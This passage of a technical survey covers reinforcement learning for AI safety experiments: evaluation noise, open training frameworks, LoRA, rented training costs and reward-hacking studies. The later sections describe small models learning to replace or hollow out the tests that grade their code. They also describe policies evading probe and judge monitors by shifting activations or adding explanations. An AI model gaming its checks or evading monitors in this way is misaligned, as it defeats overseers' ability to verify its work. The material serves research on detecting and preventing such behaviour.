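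It is harder to tell whether training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. If it only improves reliability, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts at each question. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts, and the trained version stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead in the share of questions it solved at least once. This suggests that training adds ability, but the comparison used one model and only 70 questions.

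### Random and wrong rewards

The reproductions are based on the assumption that models improve because the grader rewards correct answers. Shao and colleagues challenged this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), they found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards. A random reward can be decided by a coin toss, and an incorrect one can give 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones.

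Assigning rewards by coin toss still changes the model, because most groups of rollouts contain rewards of both 1 and 0. Over many rollouts, the resulting updates should roughly cancel out. Accuracy rises instead, and researchers disagree about why.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping was responsible. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 10% gets no further boost once it reaches 12%, but a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes good mathematical habits.

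*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that test problems had been in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* builds on this by looking inside the model, and argues that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5-Math from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Some of these answers may have changed for other reasons, so this partly assumes the conclusion.

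In reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on training problems absent from the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. That list may be incomplete, so the experiments do not rule out contamination. The paper argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model from Ai2. Ai2 released checkpoints from throughout the model's pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused data. The team trained these checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. Early checkpoints barely improved, even with correct rewards. Late pretraining checkpoints improved with correct rewards but little with random ones.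 Some runs with random rewards made large gains when they started from checkpoints saved after mid-training began.

The team then compared the last pretraining checkpoint with the first one from mid-training. It trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of rollouts. On average, the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 and 2.9. Since both checkpoints learned from the same wrong answers, this result counts against the alternative explanation that accurate models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by chance.

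Prompts without a real question can also produce gains. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also replaced the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect is not unique to Qwen.

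These results weaken the claim that leaked test answers explain all the gains. Familiarity with the type of problem may still matter, because the large gains appeared only after OLMo-2 began training on more task-focused data.

Not all Qwen models improve under uninformative rewards, either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 test when the grader reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% under a correct grader. When the grader reversed the rewards on half the questions, so that they carried no information overall, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. The outcome evidently depends on the exact model and training setup, and no single explanation covers all the results.

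### Small tests and few seeds

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves 40% of them on average, random sampling can give a single run's score a standard deviation of up to 8.9 points. Averaging 32 runs reduces this to at most 1.6 points.

Zeng and colleagues report that their trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% in a single run and 24.0% on average over 32 runs. The single-run score is close to the 43.3% that Liu and colleagues report for their own model, also from a single run. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per AIME problem to evaluate R1.

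Differences in test settings can be as large as the gains from training. The model from which DeepScaleR and Tina started has these published scores on AIME 2024:

| Source | Score |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, limit of 3,000 tokens | 2.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, limit of 8,000 tokens | 20.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 23.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | 28.8% |

DeepScaleR itself scored 43.1% in its developers' tests and 36.7% in those of Wang and colleagues. The grading software adds more uncertainty. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that changing how it extracts the final answer can move scores on MATH, a larger benchmark, by up to 10 points.

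The comparisons in *Tina* illustrate the problem. With a LoRA rank of 32 (the rank sets how many weights are trained), the model scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 and 20.0% on AIME 2025. With a rank of 64, it scored 20.0% and 30.0%, so which rank looks better depends on the test. The averages over six tests were 48.5% for rank 32 and 47.0% for rank 64, which is little evidence for either.

Wang and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint from each run using the same tests whose scores they report. This favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, so the reported improvement is probably too high. The average over six tests still rose from 41.2% to 50.6%, so luck on AIME alone does not explain the improvement.

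Reporting the best seed can mislead even more. In one condition of the random-reward experiment by Mao and colleagues, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. The mean gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Researchers who ran a single seed would most likely have found little or no gain, but with an unusually lucky seed they would have reported a very large one.

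### Studies that use a single model family

All the results in the table except SimpleRL-Zoo's come from Qwen models or models fine-tuned from them. Qwen models were convenient because they answered questions well and often checked their work even before this training. In a safety study, these traits make it hard to tell what the training caused. If a Qwen model becomes more reflective or more accurate under a new reward, the researcher needs to know whether it would have done so with rewards assigned at random.

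Qwen models also tend not to reward hack, so failing to find reward hacking in one of them is weak evidence that other model families don't do it.

Adding a second model family helps only if its models can do the task. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning, its average score rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After the model had further pretraining on mathematical text and on questions joined with their answers, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.1% to 20.7%. A failure to reproduce a Qwen result in an ordinary Llama model may therefore reflect missing skills and be weak evidence about the behaviour under study.

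Matching models by their starting scores does not solve this. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both began at 3.5% on their arithmetic problems. In their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Training each model with the ordinary reward first is safer, because it shows whether the model can learn the task at all. Another advantage of OLMo models is that researchers can search their published training data for the test problems.

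The number of seeds matters especially for rare behaviour. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, policies could overwrite the program that tested their code, and two of eight runs trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to do so. If the true rate is one in four, there is a 42% chance that a study with three seeds would produce no hacking.

Very cheap runs make such controls possible. Testing two model families with real and random rewards, using eight seeds for each combination, takes 32 runs. These would cost $960 at *TinyZero*'s upper figure of $30 each, and $144,000 at DeepScaleR's $4,500 each.

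## Open training software and rented training services

Few research groups write their own reinforcement learning software. TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zoo and DeepScaleR, all from the previous section, appear on verl's list of work built with its open-source framework. A group can also rent a complete training system and pay by the token.

### The parts of a framework

A framework joins two programs that each hold a copy of the model. The generation engine, usually vLLM or SGLang, is built to generate many rollouts at once. The trainer, often PyTorch's FSDP or NVIDIA's Megatron, computes gradients and updates the weights. Engineers have optimized the two programs separately because generation and training strain different parts of the chip, though a single program would be simpler.

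In prime-rl, a framework from the company Prime Intellect, a third process, the orchestrator, connects the trainer and the generation engine. According to Prime Intellect's *Overview*, the orchestrator sends prompts to the engine, runs any tools the policy calls, packs the scored rollouts into batches for the trainer and passes the new weights back to the engine.

A safety researcher mostly writes the task and the reward code and leaves the rest of the training framework unchanged. After each update, the framework has to send every generation engine a fresh copy of the weights, which is 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. It may also have to convert the weights, because the training and generation programs can arrange them differently.

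Tool use over several turns can also cause training errors, because some software converts the conversation into text after each tool call and then back into tokens. The same text can split into tokens in more than one way, so the trainer may train the policy on tokens it never generated. Prime-rl and NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library of environments, avoid this by keeping the original tokens from turn to turn.

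### When the two engines disagree

Even with identical weights, the generation engine and the trainer can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they add numbers in different orders and round at different points. The rollouts then come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer is updating, so training is less on-policy than it appears.

Rounding does the most damage at the output layer, which gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, that the software converts into a probability. Models commonly compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a logit of 20.06 is rounded to 20, which lowers the token's odds by about 6%. In 32-bit precision, the gap between neighbouring values near 20 is about 0.000002.

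As with stale rollouts, small differences compound over a long answer. If the two engines' log-probabilities for each token differ by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total difference over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1. A difference of that size changes the probability of the whole answer by a factor of 2.7.

The run doesn't crash when this happens. The reward may rise for a while and then level off early or collapse, and the researcher may blame the model or the task. Some software hides the problem by recomputing the "old" probabilities with the trainer, so the ratio of new to old probability starts at exactly 1 even though the generation engine sampled from a different distribution. In a safety experiment, this mismatch may be why a policy never learns to exploit a loophole.

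Khatri and colleagues measured the effect on an 8B model trained on mathematics. They fitted a curve to each run's pass rate on held-out problems to estimate the ceiling it was approaching. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision in both engines, a fix they took from MiniMax, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of their final recipe gave such estimates a margin of error of about 0.02, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

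How much the fix helps depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues report large gains with GRPO-style losses, which most small experiments use. Their final recipe uses a different loss function. When they removed the fix from that recipe, the 8B model did about as well, but Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token), did worse.

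A small group could hardly have discovered this on its own. The early comparisons took at least 3,500 GPU-hours per run on Nvidia's GB200 chips, so one pair of runs would cost about $28,000 even at the H100 price of $3.99 per GPU-hour. Most researchers depend on the framework's developers to find and fix such problems.

In May 2026, verl's developers released vexact, a generation engine that they say eliminates the mismatch. It shares its model definition with the trainer and uses batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that give the same result for a rollout however many others the GPU is processing at the same time.

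Other software leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it. The usual correction multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the probability that the generation engine recorded, with a limit on extreme values. Prime Intellect's prime-rl applies a correction of this kind by default.

Researchers can check their own setup with little compute by comparing the two engines' probabilities on the same rollouts before the first update. The weights are still identical at that point, so any difference comes from the software.

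### The main open frameworks

The table compares four frameworks, using the project pages of verl, SkyRL, Prime Intellect and NVIDIA. All four support tool use over several turns.

| Framework | Maintainer | Documented scale | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | A community project that ByteDance's Seed team started | Models of up to 671B parameters on hundreds of GPUs | TinyZero, DeepScaleR |
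| SkyRL | UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, with the company Anyscale | Guide to training a 397B model | SA-SWE-32B, a software engineering agent |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | One GPU for debugging, over 1,000 for models with more than a trillion parameters | A 32B mathematics model on 24 H200s |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | One GPU for a 1.5B model, 256 for a 32B model | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and Super |

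The frameworks TRL and OpenRLHF are also common in this field. TRL comes from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library many researchers already use to load and fine-tune models. The UK AI Security Institute modified TRL to reproduce Anthropic's work on reward hacking. OpenRLHF is an older project that the developers of verl and SkyRL credit as an influence.

Maximum scale rarely determines which option a safety group chooses. NVIDIA's example for a 1.5B model needs one GPU, while its example for a 32B model uses 32 nodes of eight GPUs, which would cost $1,021 an hour at $3.99 per GPU-hour.

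A better reason to choose a framework is that an earlier experiment already runs on it. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026), from the SkyRL team, write that code for a new training method works only on its author's framework, and that moving it to another takes days or weeks, if anyone does it at all. Updates to a framework can also break code written for it. Version 0.7 of verl dropped an older way of generating rollouts because it did not suit agents that work over many turns, so code that relies on that method needs an earlier version. Verl's example recipes record the version they need, and safety researchers who publish their code should do the same.

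Tasks are easier to move between systems than training code. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer for running agents that works with SkyRL's trainer, verl and the rented service Tinker. Prime Intellect keeps environments in a library, verifiers, that is separate from its training code. Other researchers are more likely to reuse an environment with a deliberate loophole if it is built with such a library.

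### LoRA in reinforcement learning

LoRA's added weights act as a small correction to each of the model's frozen weight matrices. For a matrix W, the corrected version is:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, so together they contain 8,192 × r weights. That is 262,144 weights at rank 32, or 1.6% of the number in W, and 8,192 at rank 1, or 0.05%.

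Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that such small corrections can match full training in reinforcement learning. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and tried a range of learning rates for each method. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full training to within the noise. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, the learning curves were almost identical, and the answers grew longer under both methods.

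LoRA's performance depends on which layers get a correction and on the learning rate. The original LoRA paper recommended correcting only the attention layers, but this worked worse than correcting the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. The best learning rate was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full training, so a researcher who switches to LoRA and keeps the old rate could wrongly conclude that LoRA learns less.

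The company attributes this to how little information each rollout carries about the reward. In a simple policy-gradient update, the reward affects the weights only through the advantage, which multiplies a direction that depends only on the rollout and the current policy. If the reward is either 0 or 1, one rollout can therefore provide at most about one bit of information about the grader's criteria, however many tokens it contains. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model can learn something from every token.

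The Llama experiment on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At most one bit of information per rollout gives a maximum of 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 LoRA for that model has about 3 million weights, more than enough to store them. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would supply at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results.

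A rollout can convey at most one bit of information, and it conveys much less on average when the behaviour is rare. If a cheat succeeds in 1% of rollouts and everything else fails, the average is about 0.08 bits per rollout. A larger LoRA would not help a policy learn a cheat that almost never appears in its rollouts.

The argument shows that LoRA has enough capacity, but not that it produces the same behaviour as full training. The experiments measured mathematical accuracy and answer length, but did not test whether both methods discover the same loopholes or whether learning to cheat on one task spreads equally far to others. Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, so independent checks are useful. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to repeat the experiments in TRL. A safety study that uses LoRA to draw conclusions about fully trained models should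 include at least one full-training run for comparison.

### What LoRA saves

LoRA saves less computation than its small number of trained parameters suggests. Training on a token normally takes three operations of similar size for each weight matrix, one to compute the output and two to compute gradients. LoRA skips the gradient for the frozen weights, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic. The saving applies only to training. If generation uses five times as much compute as training, as Ai2 estimated for its 32B model, cutting training compute by a third reduces the total by only about 5%.

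The saving in memory is much larger. Full training of an 8B model needs a gradient and two optimizer values for every weight. At four bytes each, these add 96 gigabytes to the 16 for the weights, which is too much for one 80-gigabyte H100. A rank-32 LoRA on all layers has about 88 million weights, so its gradients and optimizer values take up about 1 gigabyte. LoRA also cuts the new weights sent to the generation engine from 16 gigabytes to less than 0.2.

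LoRA therefore reduces the number of GPUs a researcher has to rent. According to verl's project page, a group called Mind Lab used LoRA with GRPO to train a trillion-parameter model on only 64 H800s.

### Renting training through Tinker

LoRA also makes it practical to sell training by the token, since many customers can share one copy of a large model and each needs only a small set of added weights. Thinking Machines Lab launched a service of this kind, Tinker, in October 2025. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes its four main functions:

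| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `sample` | Generates tokens from the current model |
| `forward_backward` | Computes gradients |
| `optim_step` | Updates the weights |
| `save_state` | Saves the state of training |

The training loop, including the reward code, runs on the researcher's own computer and calls these functions. The researcher chooses the prompts, rewards, group size and loss function, and can read every rollout to look for cheating. This is enough control for most experiments on reward hacking.

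Tinker hides the GPUs, the scheduling, the recovery from failures and the numerical details that cause mismatch between engines. Thinking Machines Lab moved Tinker to newer GPUs twice in the service's first year and updates its software without pausing customers' runs. Two runs a month apart could therefore differ for reasons the researcher can't see, so running an experiment's conditions at the same time is safer. The company also offers a loss function, StableReinforce, for runs that become unstable because the sampling and training policies have drifted apart. Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new* describes it as an early version that may still change.

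### The price of a small experiment

Tinker charges separately for reading prompts, generating tokens and training on them. The table lists November 2026 prices from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of an invented experiment with 100 steps, 16 prompts per step and a group size of 16, or 25,600 rollouts in total. Each prompt has 200 tokens and the average answer has 2,000.

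| Model | Prompts | Generation | Training | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.18 | $0.45 | $0.396 | $46.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 | $56.50 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $0.45 | $1.335 | $1.177 | $136.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $0.6975 | $5.595 | $4.103 | $521.12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $3,112.96 |

For Qwen3-8B, generation costs $30.72, training $24.78 and prompts $1.00. Testing four settings with three seeds each would cost $678. If the answers were as long as Olmo 3's (14,628 tokens), a single run would cost $393. The 35B Qwen model is cheaper than the 27B one because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

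These prices change often. Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing* that the price of generation with Qwen3.5-9B was due to rise from $1.33 to $1.995 per million tokens in July 2026. By November it was $0.807.

At $3.99 per GPU-hour, a machine with eight H100s costs $31.92 an hour, so Tinker's $56.50 price for Qwen3-8B would rent one for 106 minutes. To match that price, the machine would have to average 64 seconds per step, including startup time. But with LoRA, an 8B model fits on a single H100, which $56.50 rents for 14 hours, or eight and a half minutes per step.

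One H100 could probably finish a step well within that time. If it reached 43% of its arithmetic capacity, as Ai2 did in pretraining, the weight update would take about 42 seconds. If all 256 rollouts ran at once, reading the weights once for each of 2,000 tokens would take another 10 seconds. Long answers and idle time would lengthen the step, but even at three minutes per step the run would cost about $20.

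The difference of about $36 pays for nine hours on the same GPU. Tinker is therefore cheaper for a single run if setup and debugging would take longer than that, but a series of similar runs is cheaper on a rented GPU. Tinker also doesn't charge for the time GPUs sit idle during slow reward code or a few long rollouts.

Huynh, writing for the GPU rental company Beam, estimates that renting a GPU is cheaper than using Tinker above 40–50% utilization. The same article estimates that training costs $0.09 per million tokens on a rented A100, compared with $0.40 on Tinker before the July increase, but those prices imply a break-even point of about 23%. Both prices are for supervised fine-tuning, which involves no generation, so they are at best a rough guide for reinforcement learning.

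The argument for using a rented training service is stronger for very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 70 H100s at two bytes per parameter. The nine eight-GPU machines needed to hold them would cost $287 an hour, including the time the researcher spent on setup.

OpenAI bills its reinforcement fine-tuning by training time, so harder problems, which take the model longer, cost more. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises hosted training on prime-rl, with sandboxes included.

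Tinker's storage limits can also affect researchers who save checkpoints to track how a behaviour develops. The free plan covers 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints, whichever comes first. Twelve runs that each save ten checkpoints would exceed that limit. When a user reaches it, Tinker saves one last checkpoint and stops the session. Paid storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte per month.

Repeating an old experiment may be harder because Tinker regularly withdraws models. In June 2026 it retired all its Llama models and several from the Qwen3 family. Researchers can still download the original weights and run the same training script on their own GPUs, since SkyRL and verl now offer software that accepts code written for Tinker. But the generation engine and trainer would be different, so the first thing to check is how closely the probabilities from the engine match those from the trainer.

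## Reward hacking in small models: a $7,909 project and runs costing a dollar

A reinforcement learning run on a small model can cost less than $50, but answering a research question usually takes many runs. In late 2025, Aria Wong trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the scoring. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda advised Wong, who was preparing to join MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers. The model learned to exploit the flaw, although the prompt did not point it out, and the team compared several ways of preventing this. An ordinary run took about 12 GPU-hours, and computing for the whole project cost $7,909.

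### How Qwen3-4B learned to replace its tests

The team trained the policy on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Code that passes the tests earns 3 points, and correctly formatted code earns another 0.5. The prompt includes the name of the routine that runs the tests. Because of the flaw, if the policy's answer contains its own version of that routine, the grader runs that version instead of the real one. A developer could make this mistake by loading the tests before the answer.

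A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, the same as an honest solution, so the loophole helps the policy only on problems it would otherwise fail. At the start of training, the policy solved a problem in about 20% of attempts.

The team ran GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and a group size of 16, which made 51,200 rollouts. They trained a rank-32 LoRA, limited answers to 1,536 tokens, and switched off the model's reasoning to save money. Each run took about three hours on four H200s, and the main comparisons used three seeds.

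Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, a batch of 256 rollouts contains an attempt about once every four steps, so the policy has about 18 attempts to learn from in the first 80 steps. A batch of 32 would contain one only about every 35 steps, so an experimenter who cut the batch size to save money might see no hacking.

Hacking rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure. On new problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of answers they solved the problem but still replaced the test routine. The routine had a different name in these tests than in training, so the models had learned more than a fixed piece of code. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

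The experiment shows that a policy can turn a very rare exploit into its usual behaviour without being given instructions or examples. The results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team chose problems hard enough to bring out hacking within a reasonable number of steps.

Qwen3-4B may also have learned something about cheating before the experiment. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) point out that developers have already trained recent model families with reinforcement learning, which could affect how these models respond to a loophole. So they focused on two older models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, in a nearly identical environment. Both learned to hack, and the pattern held across five seeds.

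In these older models, many rollouts tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step. These attempts failed at first because the models wrote real tests that their own code could not pass. After about 25 steps, the models learned to cheat successfully by writing tests that checked nothing. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B and measured a hacking rate of 79.0%, close to Wong's result.

### Penalizing hacks or leaving them out

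The team tested five monitors, which flag rollouts that look like hacks. The first used the exact answer, which the experimenters could get by running the real tests. The second and third were copies of the first with 10% and 30% of the labels deliberately reversed, respectively. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fifth was a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The team tried each monitor both ways, subtracting 3 points from flagged rollouts or leaving them out of the update.

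Both methods worked with the exact monitor. Hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with filtering, and the models became at least as good at programming as those trained without the loophole. Across all five monitors, hacking broke out in one of 15 runs with penalties and four of 15 with filtering. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. With equally accurate monitors, filtering reduced programming ability by 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did.

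Filtering can fail because it shrinks the batch. In one run, the judge was bad at recognizing hacks in long answers, and the policy's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens. The judge then flagged nearly everything, and the few rollouts it let through were almost all hacks.

A penalty can fail even when the monitor is right 90% of the time:

| Type of rollout | Reward if not flagged | Reward if flagged | Average |
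|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.2 |
| Hack | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts and misses 10% of hacks. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2 + 3p, so hacking earns more whenever p is below 20%. Under GRPO, the policy's chance of solving each problem matters more than its average across problems, so hacking can keep earning more on a few very hard problems even when honest attempts earn more overall.

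Raising the penalty to 4 points would reduce the average reward for a hack to −0.1. It would also punish honest answers more severely when the monitor wrongly flags them.

### What the money bought

The funding request on Manifund, a website where donors finance research projects, lists the costs for November and December 2025, excluding salaries. Renting GPUs cost $6,300 from Vast.ai and $725 from Runpod. Access to the judge model through OpenRouter cost $884.

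Each run with a probe used five H200s for around 3.5 hours and cost the team about $60, or $3.43 per GPU-hour. At that rate, an ordinary run of 12 GPU-hours cost about $41. The $7,025 spent on GPUs would pay for about 170 ordinary runs or 117 runs with a probe.

The published comparisons account for fewer than half of them:

| Part of the study | Settings | Seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with and without the loophole, no monitor | 2 | 3 | 6 |
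| Five monitors, with penalties and with filtering | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Prompts that permit hacking during training (inoculation prompting) | about 4 | 3 | about 12 |
| Other loopholes and wordings of the prompt | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | about 20 | | about 52 |

These runs would have cost about $2,250, or a third of the GPU spending. The rest probably went to adjusting the environment, abandoned runs, testing and idle machines. Even so, the published runs took a much larger share of the total than in Ai2's reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, where the final runs took about a twelfth.

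Nanda wrote in support of the request that "the amount is high because RL is compute intensive". Each run was fairly cheap, though, and most of the money went to repeating runs. One setting with three seeds cost $123, and the 12 settings in the first two rows of the table cost about $1,600, including the extra GPU time for the probe.

The judge may have cost more than the GPUs in the runs that used it. Six published runs used a judge and produced 307,200 rollouts in total. If all $884 went to judging those runs, the judge cost $147 per run, more than three times as much as the GPUs. The true figure is probably lower, since the team also had to test different instructions for the judge. Cost was one reason the team chose a small judge model and asked for only one verdict per rollout.

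### From three seeds to ten

Three seeds are enough to notice a large effect but not to establish that a countermeasure is safe. If all three runs stay free of hacking, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Ten runs without hacking out of ten would lower that limit to 26%. Adding seven seeds to each of the 12 main settings would have taken another 84 runs and cost about $3,500 before judge fees.

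In the later paper *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda used ten seeds and doubled the length of the programming runs to 400 steps. Each run took 8 to 12 H200 GPU-hours, no more than the shorter runs had needed a year earlier. They also built two environments with different flaws. In one, a medical chatbot earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a biography writer can raise its score by inventing details.

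Hacking did not take off in any of the six 2025 runs with a probe or judge penalty, but most such runs in the new study learned to hack. The number of seeds is only one possible reason. The first probe was trained on examples of this particular hack, while the new one was trained on other kinds of deception. The judge was also a different model, and a longer run gives the policy more time to find a way around a monitor.

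Wong and colleagues again trained a probe on examples of the hack itself, taken from three earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, the policy showed no sign of evading the probe. With new seeds, the policy's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, though hacking did not take over. They would have missed this shift if they had tested only the original three seeds.

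The study also provides evidence against choosing a monitor by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples, which is a cheaper method. The judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were 85.2% and 85.7% accurate on the fixed set, but the policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. A simulated monitor with random errors and only 70% accuracy did at least as well as the ordinary probe and judge.

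A policy can't exploit random errors, but a real judge makes the same mistakes repeatedly. Under the Qwen judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was slightly worse at catching those hacks. The researchers had to train a policy against the judge to find out which weaknesses mattered.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. On a training set where the model initially succeeded on 49% of attempts instead of 20%, only six of ten unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues continued the runs on easy problems to 800 steps to check whether hacking was just delayed, and saw little change. They lacked the budget to extend the other runs.

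The paper compares at least 40 settings across the three environments. With ten seeds each, that makes 400 runs and 3,200 to 4,800 GPU-hours, or roughly $13,000 to $19,000 at $3.99 per GPU-hour. This estimate excludes judge fees and any unpublished runs.

### How much the timing varies between runs

Even with ten seeds, results in one setting may be a poor guide to results in another. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 experiments in 33 settings, mostly with Wong's loophole. They used about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $10,600 at DeepScaleR's rate of $1.18 per hour. A run with Qwen3-4B took 49 GPU-hours on average.

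They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of all rollouts hack. For each of eight training recipes, they repeatedly divided ten runs into two sets of five and compared the median onsets. The two medians differed by 23.5% on average. So if hacking starts at step 100 under one recipe and at step 120 under another, five runs of each may not be enough to tell the recipes apart.

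The training recipe affected when hacking began, as did the seed. It tended to begin earlier with more rollouts per prompt and when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. The effect of order fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems help, because an easy-to-hard order leaves mostly hard problems for later in training, when honest solutions are rare.

Deng and colleagues used these runs to build a simulator that could replace some of the training. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer, and estimates how each batch changes them. They fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, which took 133 GPU-hours in total. It predicted the median onset for Qwen3-4B with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate based on five real runs.

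The simulator costs more than this suggests. It requires data on how the larger model behaves before training, which the researchers collected by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is over a million rollouts, the same number that 20 of Wong's original runs produced. They need to do this only once for each starting model, so the method saves the most when a group compares many recipes.

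The group used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. The simulator could help to plan a study of this loophole, but it learns from labelled examples, so it works only for loopholes that researchers already know about and can detect.

### Runs for less than a dollar

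Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a training run that cost $0.64 and took half an hour. The $7,909 spent on Wong's project would pay for more than 12,000 such runs. Prime Intellect sells computing power and hosted training, so it has an interest in making such experiments look easy. But the price is plausible, because the model has only about a billion parameters, the answers are short, and the run's 12,800 rollouts (100 steps of 128) are only a quarter as many as in Wong's runs.

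The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, writes a short text that has to meet requirements such as containing no commas. A program checks them and computes a score. The experimenters add a hidden reward for using a particular word, such as "silver", which the prompt never mentions:

total reward = (1 − w) × task score + w × hidden reward

Here w is the weight of the hidden reward. In one set of runs, the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, and the company tried hidden words that varied in how common they were in such stories.

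| Hidden word | Share of answers before training | Steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

At step 100, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of answers and was still becoming more common. Prime Intellect concludes that reinforcement learning can amplify any behaviour the model occasionally produces, however rare.

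The evidence for the rarest words is weak. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, which suggests they come from 640 answers. "Tuesday" would then have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.004% and 0.87%, so the table cannot show how the delay depends on rarity below about 1%. The company also gives only one result per word and no measure of how much results vary between seeds.

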